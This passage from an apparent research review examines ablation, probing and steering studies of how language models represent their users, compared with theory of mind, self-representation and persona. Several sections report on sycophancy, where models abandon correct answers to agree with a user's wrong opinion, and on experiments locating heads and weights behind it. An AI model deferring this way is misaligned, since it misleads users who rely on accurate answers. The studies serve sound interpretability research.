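Even if a well-controlled ablation impairs one skill and spares others, it would still be unclear what the ablated part contributes. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied four tests to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The models solved simple problems involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

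Qwen's heads for adding and subtracting times gave some of the most promising results:

| Test | Result for Qwen's time problems |
|---|---|
| Does ablation impair the skill? | Yes. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.9, and by at most 0.5 on other kinds of problem. |
| Can a probe read the task from the heads? | Yes. Across Qwen's selected sets of heads, probes identified the kind of problem with 77–91% accuracy. |
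| Does restoring the original activation repair the damage? | Mostly. Restoring the leading head while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. |
| Does the activation carry the operation into another prompt? | No. Moving it from an addition problem to a subtraction problem did not specifically transfer addition. |

In the last test, the log-probability of the answer from the addition problem rose by 1.21. It rose even more, by 1.34, when Quirke took the activation from another problem with the same operation as the target, so the head seemed to carry general context from the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

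In eight of the representative cases Quirke summarizes, restoring activations in the prompt repaired most of the damage, but the operation didn't transfer cleanly in any of them. The models may still have a transferable representation of the operation. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and heads may share the information with MLP blocks. A known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The transfer test may therefore miss information that an explicit instruction overrides.

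The equivalent test for user modelling would copy a head's activation from a conversation with a French user into one with a Japanese user, then ask the model for the exchange rate. If the head carries nationality, the answer should shift from the yen towards the euro. An activation from another Japanese user should not have this effect. Without that comparison, a head that only helps the model keep track of the conversation could be mistaken for part of a user model.

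### Which direction to ablate

Researchers often find a candidate direction by training a probe, but the direction that best detects an attribute may not be the one that best controls it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found this mismatch in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

They compared a range of directions given by

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

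Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as true and false answers, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each group. With a small $\lambda$, the direction gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within the groups, which helps it to tell them apart. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the simple difference between the means. ($\lambda$ is not a dose here.)

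Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, so that no direction would look more effective merely because it disturbed the model more. For lesion experiments, divergence on unrelated text is probably a better measure of severity than divergence on the test items, where losing the target skill itself changes the output. However, equal disturbance on unrelated text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the tasks.

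In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the direction that steered best was either among the best for probing or closer than those to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe produced only 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. When the probing and steering texts matched, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

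Ablating a probe's direction can leave much of the targeted attribute in place. Suppose the representations of experts and novices differ by 1 along each of two dimensions, but the variance within each group is 1 along the first and 9 along the second. The best probe gives the second dimension only a ninth of the weight of the first, because it is noisier. Projecting out the probe's direction therefore leaves about 88% of the difference along the second dimension. If the model uses that dimension to tailor its replies, user modelling could survive the ablation, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that user modelling didn't depend on expertise.

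Projecting out the mean difference makes the two groups' averages identical, because the whole difference between them lies along that direction. But it also removes everything else that varies along that direction, which may include information the comparison skill needs. This lesion therefore risks being too broad, whereas ablating the probe's direction risks removing too little. Sadeghi and Becker tested steering, not ablation, so their results don't show which risk is greater. An experimenter could try both directions and train a new probe after each lesion. If the new probe can still identify experts, good performance after the lesion isn't evidence that the model can do without the information.

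## What ablating user representations has shown

A test for a double dissociation needs four results, because experimenters have to measure two skills after each of two lesions. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published all four for user modelling and another skill. Existing studies give at most two, both from the same lesion, and several give only one. Some studies write new information into the model instead of removing any.

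### Removing race, gender and age

Yan and colleagues ran the most extensive set of lesions, removing the effects of one user attribute and checking whether the effects of another survived. They used GPT-4o to write 50 sets of matched conversations. The conversations in each set cover the same topics, but the user's messages contain either neutral filler or cues such as foods, hobbies and slang. The user never states an identity, and every conversation ends with the same request for five films. In the lesion experiments, two of the user's messages hinted at one attribute, such as race, and two at another, such as gender.

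The researchers found a direction for each attribute by subtracting the activations for neutral conversations from those for cued ones and averaging the differences. They then removed any component along the other attribute's direction and projected the result out of a few layers in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B).

GPT-4o labelled each recommended film as associated with a particular race, gender or age group, or as neutral. The score for an attribute is the share of the five films labelled as associated with a particular group, so a change of 0.2 equals one film per list. A human annotator agreed with 93% of a sample of the race labels and 83% of the gender labels, but only 63% of the age labels.

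Three models, three pairs of attributes and two possible targets make 18 settings. Content associated with the removed attribute fell significantly in seven of them, and in three of those seven the other attribute was unaffected. Four of the nine pairs are the most informative:

| Change in labelled films | First attribute removed | Second attribute removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, race and gender | race +0.006, gender −0.009 | race +0.004, gender −0.169 |
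| Llama, race and gender | race −0.030, gender +0.002 | race −0.002, gender +0.014 |
| Mistral, gender and age | gender −0.039, age −0.003 | gender +0.027, age −0.024 |
| Qwen, race and age | race −0.130, age −0.104 | age +0.009 (no figure for race) |

Every fall in a removed attribute shown here is statistically significant.

In Mistral, ablating the gender representation reduced gendered films by almost one per list and did not affect race, which is a clean single dissociation. Ablating the race representation had no real effect on race, so it can't show that race depends on anything that gender doesn't. In Llama, only the race ablation worked.

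After ablation, Mistral lost gender and kept race, while Llama lost race and kept gender. Combining these results into a double dissociation would require assuming universality, which is doubtful for language models that different companies trained on different data.

In Qwen, the race lesion lowered age content almost as much as race content. When Yan and colleagues removed gender from Qwen's conversations about gender and age, age content fell by 0.128 and gender content by only 0.030. They conclude that the lesion suppresses personalisation along a shared identity axis in this model. In Llama, removing age lowered race content by 0.026 and gender content by 0.028 but did not lower age content in either pair. A direction's label therefore does not reliably indicate which content will fall when the direction is removed.

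### The one candidate for a double dissociation

Mistral's gender and age representations are the only pair in which removing each one lowered its own target content. They also form a full crossover, because gender content was lower after removing gender than after removing age, and the reverse was true for age content. But there are several reasons not to treat this as a double dissociation of two mechanisms.

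The effects are small. The gender lesion removed about one gendered film per five lists, and the age lesion about one age-related film per eight lists. These results also come from the best of nine pairs, and the researchers chose the strength of each lesion that produced the largest fall in its target.

Gender content may have risen after the age lesion simply because a list has only five places, so losing a film that reflected the user's age left room for one that reflected the user's gender. Yan and colleagues found signs of such competition between race and gender in Llama. In five of six combinations of cues, lists with more films reflecting the user's race tended to have fewer reflecting the user's gender, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.49.

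A single quantity, such as a tendency in Mistral to favour gendered films over age-related ones, could account for the whole pattern. The gender lesion would weaken this tendency and the age lesion would strengthen it, and weakening it would happen to have no effect on age content. Ruling this out would require a reversed association, in which both scores fall together in at least one comparison. The only candidate is the fall of 0.003 in age content after the gender lesion, which is indistinguishable from no change.

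Even a convincing result would show only that a model represents the user's gender and age with different parts. It would not show that either part is specific to the user, because the model might use both for anyone it reads about.

### Removal or reversal

The strength of the lesions matters more than any of this. In the formula given earlier for projection, a strength of 1 removes the activation's coordinate along the direction, while a strength of 5 multiplies it by −4. Yan and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 and reported each target at the one that worked best. An appendix also gives the results at exactly 1. For the seven significant settings, they compare as follows:

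| Attribute removed (other attribute present) | Best strength | Change at best strength | Change at exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, gender (race) | 5 | −0.169 | −0.009 |
| Llama, race (gender) | 2 | −0.030 | −0.017 |
| Mistral, gender (age) | 5 | −0.039 | −0.005 |
| Mistral, age (gender) | 5 | −0.024 | −0.011 |
| Qwen, race (age) | 4 | −0.130 | −0.059 |
| Qwen, race (gender) | 5 | −0.092 | −0.019 |
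| Qwen, gender (age) | 5 | −0.030 | +0.018 |

None of the selective cases, shown in the first three rows, is significant at exact removal. Mistral's loss of gendered films shrinks from 0.169 to 0.009 under that test. The 0.169 loss comes from reversing and amplifying the gender signal, so it is evidence of selective steering, not selective removal.

Only three falls remain significant at exact removal, one for age in Mistral and one for race in each of Qwen's two pairs. No pair has the two significant falls that a double dissociation requires, so the candidate double dissociation disappears as well.

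The race results in Qwen are the best evidence of a real lesion. The researchers' first sham ablation removed a random direction, which was probably much milder than the real lesion, so they ran a stricter sham, scaled at each token to change the activation by as much as the real lesion did. Exact removal lowered race content by 0.060 and 0.018 in the two pairs, whereas the stricter sham raised it by 0.009 and 0.005. Qwen's recommendations therefore seem to depend on something along the direction removed in the real lesion.

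The failures are harder to interpret, because the ablation may have missed the representation it was meant to remove. Yan and colleagues could reconstruct much of the activation change in a two-cue conversation from versions of the same conversation with one cue each. The average fit was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.10 when they used one-cue versions of a different conversation. A direction averaged over many conversations therefore probably misses much of what the cues add in any one of them.

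The effect of ablation also depended on how the direction was found. In Qwen, the age direction derived from hints didn't lower age content, but one derived from conversations in which users stated their age lowered it by 0.155 at a strength of 5. So if ablating one direction has no effect, the model may still have a representation of age that can be removed using another.

### What the film experiments compare

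Yan and colleagues also tested the lesioned models on 500 questions from five subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points, and at exact removal it fell by no more than 0.6. This is the only result in the study that compares personalisation with a different kind of skill, and it looks like a single dissociation.

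Unfortunately, film recommendations are much easier to disturb than exam answers. A slight change in probabilities can alter a list drawn from thousands of reasonable films, but an exam question has only one right answer, and the model may give it a much higher probability than the others. At a strength of 5, the overlap with the original recommendations fell to between 0.39 and 0.59, and the stricter sham also changed what the films were about. For a similar reason, Lashley's rats lost the ability to run the complex maze before the simple one.

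The MMLU questions also don't require inferences about anybody, so scores could have stayed the same even if the lesion had damaged a general ability to work out people's attributes from hints.

Yan and colleagues also note that their cues carry a topic as well as an identity, and they explicitly avoid claiming that the models infer an identity first. A model that has just read about Kwanzaa may recommend films about Black families because they continue the topic, without inferring anything about the user. Researchers could check this by giving the same cue about somebody else, for example by having the user mention a neighbour's Kwanzaa party. If the recommendations for the user shifted just as much, the lesion would be removing a topic rather than part of a user model.

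The researchers also didn't train a new probe after the removal, so the models might have kept the information about the user without using it to choose films.

### Heads that help imitate one person

Other researchers have looked for attention heads instead of directions. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, used a benchmark in which a model sees examples of a person's past work and has to continue in the same manner, for instance by writing a headline as that journalist would. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much less probable the reference answer became. With $L$ for the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, the score of a head $h$ is

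$$\mathrm{PCS}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\text{model without } h) - L(\text{full model})\big].$$

They call the heads with the highest scores preference heads.

The score measures how much a head helps to predict the answer, not how much it helps to personalise it, so a head that keeps sentences grammatical would also score well. Suppose that disabling a head raises the loss by 0.30 when the model sees the journalist's past headlines and by 0.28 when it doesn't. Because the definition doesn't subtract the effect without the headlines, the head scores 0.30, even though only 0.02 of that has to do with the journalist.

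Zhang and colleagues then used the preference heads to strengthen personalisation. At each word, they ran the model with and without these heads and exaggerated the difference in word scores. A word that scored 4 with the heads and 3 without them might end up with 5. Using the same number of randomly chosen heads gave consistently worse results, so the choice of heads mattered.

The method's results varied by task. For news headlines, it slightly beat three rival methods on Llama-3-8B. For academic papers, the titles it produced shared fewer words with the real titles than any rival's did, on all three models tested. One rival contrasts the model with a version that lacks its retrieval heads, which look up information earlier in the text. Retrieving phrases from a person's past papers may help more with such titles than any representation of the person.

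When Zhang and colleagues selected the preference heads separately for each user, the sets barely overlapped. They conclude that different users engage different heads. If so, a single lesion could not disable user modelling, because there would be no common component to remove.

But unreliable scores would give the same result. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two sets of 30 chosen at random would share less than one head on average. One could tell the two explanations apart by splitting a single user's examples in half and selecting heads from each half, but the paper doesn't report such a test. High agreement between the two selections would support user-specific heads, and low agreement would suggest noise.

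It does report that the sets become more stable as they grow, but this would be true of any ranking, even a random one, because each larger set contains the smaller ones. The 10 highest-scoring heads make up 50% of the top 20, and the 50 highest-scoring heads make up 83% of the top 60.

The study also didn't test a comparison skill, such as answering exam questions or imitating a set of anonymous examples, in a model without the preference heads. The imitation test would be particularly informative, because copying a style from examples doesn't require a representation of a person. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the method's headlines to be more fluent and more accurate than those of one rival, but the method produced those headlines by exaggerating the heads' contribution rather than removing them.

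### Writing a new belief about the user

Steering experiments have come closer than lesion experiments to isolating a user model, but they can't show that the network needs what they isolate. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) forced a network to pass everything it had inferred about a user through a narrow channel.

The experiment used two copies of the same frozen model. The first read a conversation, most often a real chatbot conversation or an adversarial prompt. The second answered multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income was low, middle or high, without seeing the conversation. One trained matrix extracted 128 numbers from the first copy's activations, and another, $B$, wrote them into the second copy's activations. These numbers were the second copy's only information about the user. Training adjusted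 only the two matrices, until the second copy's answers resembled those the model gives when it has read the conversation.

The channel covers 13 attributes, including gender, education, emotional state and trust in AI. To change one of them, Holmov and colleagues added the average difference between two groups of users, such as those the model took to be men and those it took to be women. They counted how often the model's answers about the user changed. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

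| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Writing through the trained channel, targeted attribute | 78% |
| Writing through the trained channel, the 12 other attributes | 37% |
| Adding the equivalent difference directly to the activations | 21% |
| Adding a random vector | 13% |

So the channel is effective but only moderately selective. Its advantage over direct steering was smaller in other models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B, where even a random vector changed 27% of answers.

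Some of the 37% may be reasonable inference rather than unwanted leakage. If a model's representation of its user changes from banker to student, its estimate of the user's income might sensibly fall too. Measuring how much of the change is reasonable inference would require comparing it with the change that occurs when a conversation reveals the same attribute in words.

Some attributes may be impossible to ablate selectively. The steering directions for four of the 13 attributes, including the user's trust in AI and tolerance for its mistakes, were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, so removing one would remove most of the others. Holmov and colleagues also found that what a model infers about the user's intentions influences whether it refuses a request.

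In terms of the two-by-two table, this study fills no cell, because it disables nothing. The trained matrix does offer an obvious lesion, though. Its columns have length one and are at right angles to each other, so

$$h' = (I - BB^\top)h$$

would remove everything the channel can carry, which is 128 of the 4,096 dimensions of the activation. If the model's replies stopped fitting the user while its inferences about other people remained accurate, the case for a separable user model would be much stronger. All 13 attributes in the existing tests belong to the user, so they don't show whether the channel also affects what the model infers about a neighbour.

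The study also found that how well probes generalize depends on their training data. Probes trained on messages containing prepared statements about the user scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations, while probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7 on both. Lesioning a representation found with scripted cues, like those Yan and colleagues used, might therefore miss part of what the model uses with real people.

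### Fourteen neurons for France

Choi and colleagues made a more precise edit to Llama 3.1 8B. They traced which neurons contributed when the model inferred a user's country from a self-description, and selected the most influential ones by hand. This gave them 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.

The researchers then pushed one group of neurons towards extreme values while the model read a message from a user of another nationality. In one message, the user said they couldn't start the day without kimchi stew. The model had to fill in the country in a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user, and the harder the neurons were pushed, the more probable the country linked to them became. The separate network trained to read the user model from activations also detected the change, although its training had included no such edits.

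This shows that 14 neurons can change what the model infers about a user's country. But the researchers only increased the neurons' activation. They didn't disable the neurons to see whether the model could still recognise a French user, and they didn't test any other skill. The neurons might represent France in general, in which case disabling them would also impair skills unrelated to the user.

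In another experiment, they adjusted the activations until the reading network reported a different attribute, then checked whether the replies had also changed. When that network used only one middle layer, the reported attribute changed readily but the replies changed much less. An ablation could fail in the same way, by hiding an attribute from the reading network while leaving it available to the model.

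### Deferring to the user's opinion

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong, includes ablation experiments that test better skills for comparison. The user's opinion is a simple kind of information about the user, because the user usually states it outright.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, collected science questions that a model answers correctly until the user gives a wrong answer as their opinion. They then copied activations, one layer at a time, from the run without the opinion into the run with it to see where this restored the correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to influence the final position in the text at about layer 12, but the model selected its answer only from layer 17 onwards.

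To help separate these steps, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they swapped the letters of two answer options, which changed the correct letter without introducing an opinion. Late heads, which they call answer retrieval heads, mattered both with an opinion and with swapped letters, and a head's effect in one case strongly predicted its effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85). Some early heads, which they call opinion heads, mattered only when there was an opinion.

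Disabling a few opinion heads, the attention heads that carry the user's opinion, removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely affected accuracy on the same questions when the user offered no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important opinion heads were also among the top ten for questions without lettered options, and the same heads carried opinions that described an answer without using any of its words, so they weren't simply copying a letter.

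This is the clearest single dissociation of the group, because the comparison uses the same questions. Disabling the answer retrieval heads couldn't supply the other half of a double dissociation, because the user's opinion works by changing which answer those heads select. Without them, the model would presumably be unable to give either the user's answer or the correct one. When one process feeds into another, damage to the later process impairs both skills.

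The intact accuracy also does not show that the opinion heads are specific to the user. They might carry any answer that someone in the text proposes. The right comparison would be the same claim from a different person.

### The same claim from someone else

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four frontier models could answer correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied the claim's source. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually gave the source's answer.

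Models also deferred to the user about as often when they were told that only an independent grader would read the answer. This counts against the idea that they agree in order to please the user.

Models that resist the user's suggestions also tend to resist suggestions from other sources. When Shapira and colleagues included questions on which a correction would help, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a more credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Instructions not to be sycophantic lowered both rates, even though they mentioned only the user.

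The researchers then zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to the user in open models. This significantly reduced deference and left performance on standard benchmarks largely intact, but it also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Comparing deference only with benchmark performance would have missed this second effect and suggested that the models had machinery devoted to the user. The weights most important for deference overlapped considerably with those most important for accepting corrections, even though the researchers had chosen which weights to remove without looking at how the models treated other sources.

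What the lesion seemed to show therefore depended on the comparison skill. The same could be true of the opinion heads in Chen and colleagues' experiment and the directions that Yan and colleagues removed. Other abilities survived in both studies, but neither group tested whether the model could still do the same task with information about another person.

Shapira and colleagues' results don't rule out a user-specific mechanism. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. A user model might explain that difference, which is the part of sycophancy that a future lesion should target. Models could also use the same mechanism to accept claims from users and third parties, but separate mechanisms to infer their age or nationality from hints.

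*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that a personalised chatbot's history of what the user has said can lead it to give false answers that fit those earlier statements. The paper attributes this to entangled representations of the user and of facts. Its correction made factual answers more accurate while preserving performance on personalised questions, so the entanglement is loose enough that the distortion can be reduced without destroying personalisation. But the correction improved a skill rather than disabling one, so it doesn't supply the second lesion needed for a double dissociation either.

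### The missing reverse lesion

Researchers have made lesions in both directions for other pairs of skills in language models. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) located components for recalling facts and for solving linguistic puzzles, disabled each set in turn and reported these changes in accuracy:

| | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components disabled | −15% | −2% |
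| Reasoning components disabled | −3% | −14% |
| Random components of equal size disabled | −2% | −2% |

The table has a number in every cell and shows a full crossover. The last row shows that removing the same amount at random does little harm. This control matches the lesions in size but not in severity, so the result is still open to some of the objections already discussed.

On a larger scale, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled neurons selected using 46 tasks in six models. Disabling neurons for language tasks introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved the models' reasoning. Disabling neurons for physical reasoning led the models to wrong conclusions, though their sentences were still well formed. Testing for dissociation in both directions is therefore feasible, at least for skills as different as these.

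No published study seems to include a lesion that impairs another skill while leaving user modelling intact. This is probably because most researchers in this area wanted to reduce stereotyping or sycophancy, or to improve personalisation, and had no reason to make a model worse at something else.

The existing single dissociations may only show that adapting to a user is more fragile than the comparison skills. That difference in fragility could not easily explain a lesion that left a model unable to work out a neighbour's nationality but still able to work out the user's from equally faint hints.

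Looking for a double dissociation would take only modest work. Choi and colleagues, Holmov and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so candidate neurons, directions and heads already exist for the same model. Researchers could disable each of them and ask the same questions about the user and about the neighbour, then search for components that matter only for the neighbour. That search might start with ablation studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe.

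## User modelling compared with theory of mind, self-representation and language

User modelling counts as separable from another skill if it depends on any part of the network that the other skill doesn't use, so the condition is easier to meet when the two skills have less in common. Few people would deny, for example, that inferring a user's nationality from a remark about the Eiffel Tower uses some parts of a model that naming the capital of Peru doesn't.

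A lesion that impairs user modelling and spares factual recall tells us little about whether a model represents its user separately from other people. Suppose one researcher thinks the model has parts specifically for its user, and another thinks it only has parts for people in general. Both expect recall to survive a well-aimed lesion, so even a clean result gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between their theories. Only the first researcher expects to find a lesion that removes inferences about the user but leaves intact equally difficult inferences about someone else, such as a neighbour.

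| Skill that survives the lesion | What the lesion may still have damaged |
|---|---|
| Recalling the capital of Peru | Any use of information from the conversation |
| Repeating a sentence from earlier in the conversation | Any inference about people |
| Working out what a story character believes | Inferring anyone's attributes from hints |
| Inferring the neighbour's nationality from equally faint hints | Little except what concerns the user, or the place of the hints in the text |

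Tracking a character's beliefs is fairly similar to user modelling. To correct a user's misconception, a chatbot has to distinguish what the user believes from what is true, as it does for a character in a story.

Distant skills are still useful for detecting general damage. If a lesion impairs inferences about both the user and the neighbour, it may have damaged a mechanism for inferring things about people, or it may have damaged the model more generally. Intact recall makes the second explanation less likely. Close skills share so many parts with user modelling that a lesion must be very precise to separate them.

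### Theory of mind and finding one's place in a text

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, traced theory of mind to a tiny share of the weights in 14 language models. Their study later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. They began by estimating how much changing each weight $\theta_i$ would harm performance on stories about people's beliefs. With $\ell_k$ for the model's loss on story $k$, the estimate is the average squared gradient,

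$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_k}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

They selected the most sensitive weights in each matrix, excluded any that also ranked highly for ordinary web text, and set the rest to the average of the matrix's other weights.

In one test story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model has to identify what the bag contains and what Sam thinks it contains. In another type of story, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Each false-belief story has three variants in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam opens the bag.

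Changing at most 0.003% of the weights in Llama-3-8B lowered its average score from 61.7% to 49.0%. Changing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. But the average combines false-belief stories with true-belief ones, and separating them gives a less consistent picture:

| Average score before and after the lesion | False-belief stories | True-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 57% → 26% | 63% → 57% |
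| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% → 53% | 62% → 50% |
| Qwen2-7B | 39% → 39% | 73% → 51% |

In Llama-3-8B, the lesion mainly affected performance on false beliefs, as one would expect if it had removed the model's ability to distinguish a character's view from reality. In Qwen2-7B, the whole loss came from stories in which the character's view matches reality, so the lesion seems to have damaged the model's ability to follow the story.

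Other tests support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues asked the models to repeat passages of up to 100 tokens word for word, which requires no understanding of minds, and most of the lesioned models did markedly worse, especially on long passages. The score counts how many of the original tokens appear in the answer and ignores their order, so it may understate the damage. Most models also lost accuracy on MMLU, though less on questions about global facts and school mathematics than on those about moral scenarios or logical fallacies.

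The likely cause is damage to how the models use word positions. In most current models, attention heads compare vectors that have been rotated by an angle that depends on each token's position. The sensitive weights were concentrated in the most active parts of these vectors. Many heads direct spare attention to the first token of a text, and after the lesion some of it went to other tokens, such as punctuation. Jamba, a model that doesn't use this rotation, had no comparable set of weights, and the same procedure slightly raised its score. In *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, a news account of the published study, Petrova (2025) notes that what looks like a sophisticated skill may emerge from more basic mechanisms for language and context.

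Wu and colleagues also reported results for the most harmful of 25 lesion sizes for each model. This exaggerates the effect if they used the same stories to choose the size and to measure the effect. The random lesions matched the targeted ones in size but not in severity.

A lesion like this would probably impair user modelling too, because a model has to find hints about its user in earlier messages. An experimenter who tested only user modelling and false-belief reasoning would see both decline and might infer that they share a single social mechanism. Asking the model to repeat a passage would reveal the more general problem.

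### Belief, reality and the choice of neighbour

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined two skills that are even closer in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Their models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then completed a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's real colour.

The researchers searched for a small set of directions whose activations, when copied from one run to another, would change the answer. At the colour word, directions trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87–95% of their usual effect. The models apparently store both colours in the same format, which Steele and colleagues call a value slot.

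In the model's activations at the end of the question, they found directions that determine which of the two colours the model reports, and they call these directions a router. Copying the router's activations from a sentence about a different object in a third colour only switched the answer between the two colours already in the text. It never made the model answer with the third colour.

They then projected the routers out of OLMo-2-7B during normal operation:

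| Accuracy in OLMo-2-7B | Question about belief | Question about reality |
|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 95.6% | 100% |
| Router matched to the question removed | 0% | 2.2% |
| Router for the other question removed | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |

Removing random directions also had almost no effect. This is a double dissociation between two skills that use the same sentence, colours and value slot. Without the matched router, the model tended to give the other colour, so it still had both colours but had lost the ability to choose between them.

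The evidence comes from a narrow set of short sentences, and it is weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, which answered only 60% of belief questions and 77% of reality questions correctly before the lesion. The result also depends on where the experimenter intervenes. Intervening only on the value slot would have shown no separation between belief and reality. A probe at the same word would have suggested that they were separate, because in one model it distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly.

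In a companion paper, Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, compared belief with other contexts in which a flower might have a different colour, such as yesterday, a painting or a hypothetical situation. They trained directions to switch the answer in one context and applied them in the others. Their transfer index is

$$\frac{\text{effect in other contexts} - \text{effect of random directions}}{\text{effect in the original context} - \text{effect of random directions}},$$

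so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete transfer. It averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion parameters, and belief was not a special case.

Belief tracking therefore seems to use a separate mechanism from tracking reality, but to share one with tracking what was true yesterday or what a painting shows. The two papers' results are not strictly comparable, because they use different models and the second steers activations without removing anything. Even so, they suggest that any claim about whether belief tracking is separate should name the skill it is being compared with.

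User modelling might have a similar structure. A model could store "French" in the same way for anyone, and use a router to retrieve the user's nationality when a question depends on it. If the prompt also describes a neighbour of another nationality, removing the router should make the model answer as if the user had the neighbour's nationality, while damaging the shared store should impair answers about both people. Experimenters could distinguish these two kinds of damage by recording which wrong answers the model gives as well as how many.

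The companion paper also separates two uses of the same information. Qwen2.5-3B had either to report an object's colour or to apply a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Directions trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the recipient. Directions trained to change the recipient also did so every time, but they changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where directions trained to change the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

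If user attributes work in the same way, a lesion could change what a model says when asked about its user without making its other replies less suited to that user. Answering "Which country am I from?" and choosing the user's currency when asked for an exchange rate may be separate skills.

### Which messages are the model's own

To learn about a user from a conversation, a model must distinguish the user's remarks from its own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical texts in messages from the assistant, the user or the system (which carries the developer's instructions), so that only the message's label and formatting differed.

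They measured the distances $D$ between a model's activations for the three versions and calculated

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}.$$

A low value means that the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is separate from both. By this measure, 13 of 25 open-weight models consistently mark their own messages with what Li and colleagues call a self-index. When asked who had written a message, seven of these 13 models recognised their own, and none of the other 12 did. If the two properties were unrelated, there would be only a 0.4% chance that all seven were among the 13.

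To remove the mark, the researchers took eight directions per layer and replaced the activations along them with those from the same text in a user message, which is less disruptive than setting them to zero. In all seven configurations tested (six models, one of them with and without reasoning), the rate at which the model claimed its own messages fell to 7% or less. Giving a user message the activations from an assistant message along these directions made the model claim the user's words, though only weakly in some models.

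After the lesion, the models could still find the last number in the message and multiply two-digit numbers, with at least 93% accuracy. This is a convincing single dissociation, but neither skill requires knowing who wrote anything. A closer comparison would test whether the models can still tell the user's messages from the system's. If they could, the lesion would have removed something specific to the model's own role. If they couldn't, it might have damaged a general record of who said what.

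The mark seems to serve more than one purpose. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer had chosen a secret number. In the configurations that could play the game, the edits changed whether the model acted as the chooser or the guesser, even though nobody asked who had written the message.

Some of the mark may come from formatting. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B normally attributes its own messages to itself with a probability of 0.79, but this fell to 0.10 when Li and colleagues left out an empty reasoning block that its template adds to assistant messages. They reply that the edits can also make a model attribute a user message to itself, and user messages have no such block. The mark concerns the role that the conversation assigns to a message, since the model need not have written the text.

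Removing the mark that distinguishes the assistant's text from the user's could disrupt user modelling indirectly. For example, if the assistant has written a first-person story about life in Lyon at the user's request, a model without the mark might attribute the story to the user and infer that the user is French. The lesion would then impair user modelling without damaging any representation of nationality.

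If the 12 models without a self-index can keep the user's attributes apart from those in their own earlier messages as well as the other 13 can, user modelling probably doesn't normally need a self-index. This would be weaker evidence than a lesion because it would compare different models.

### Heads for the assistant's persona

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied the character a chatbot adopts. They used system prompts to make Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B adopt six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate ones, and looked for attention heads that contributed to the change. In each model, the same three heads in one layer ranked highest for every persona. The researchers call them Style Modulation Heads.

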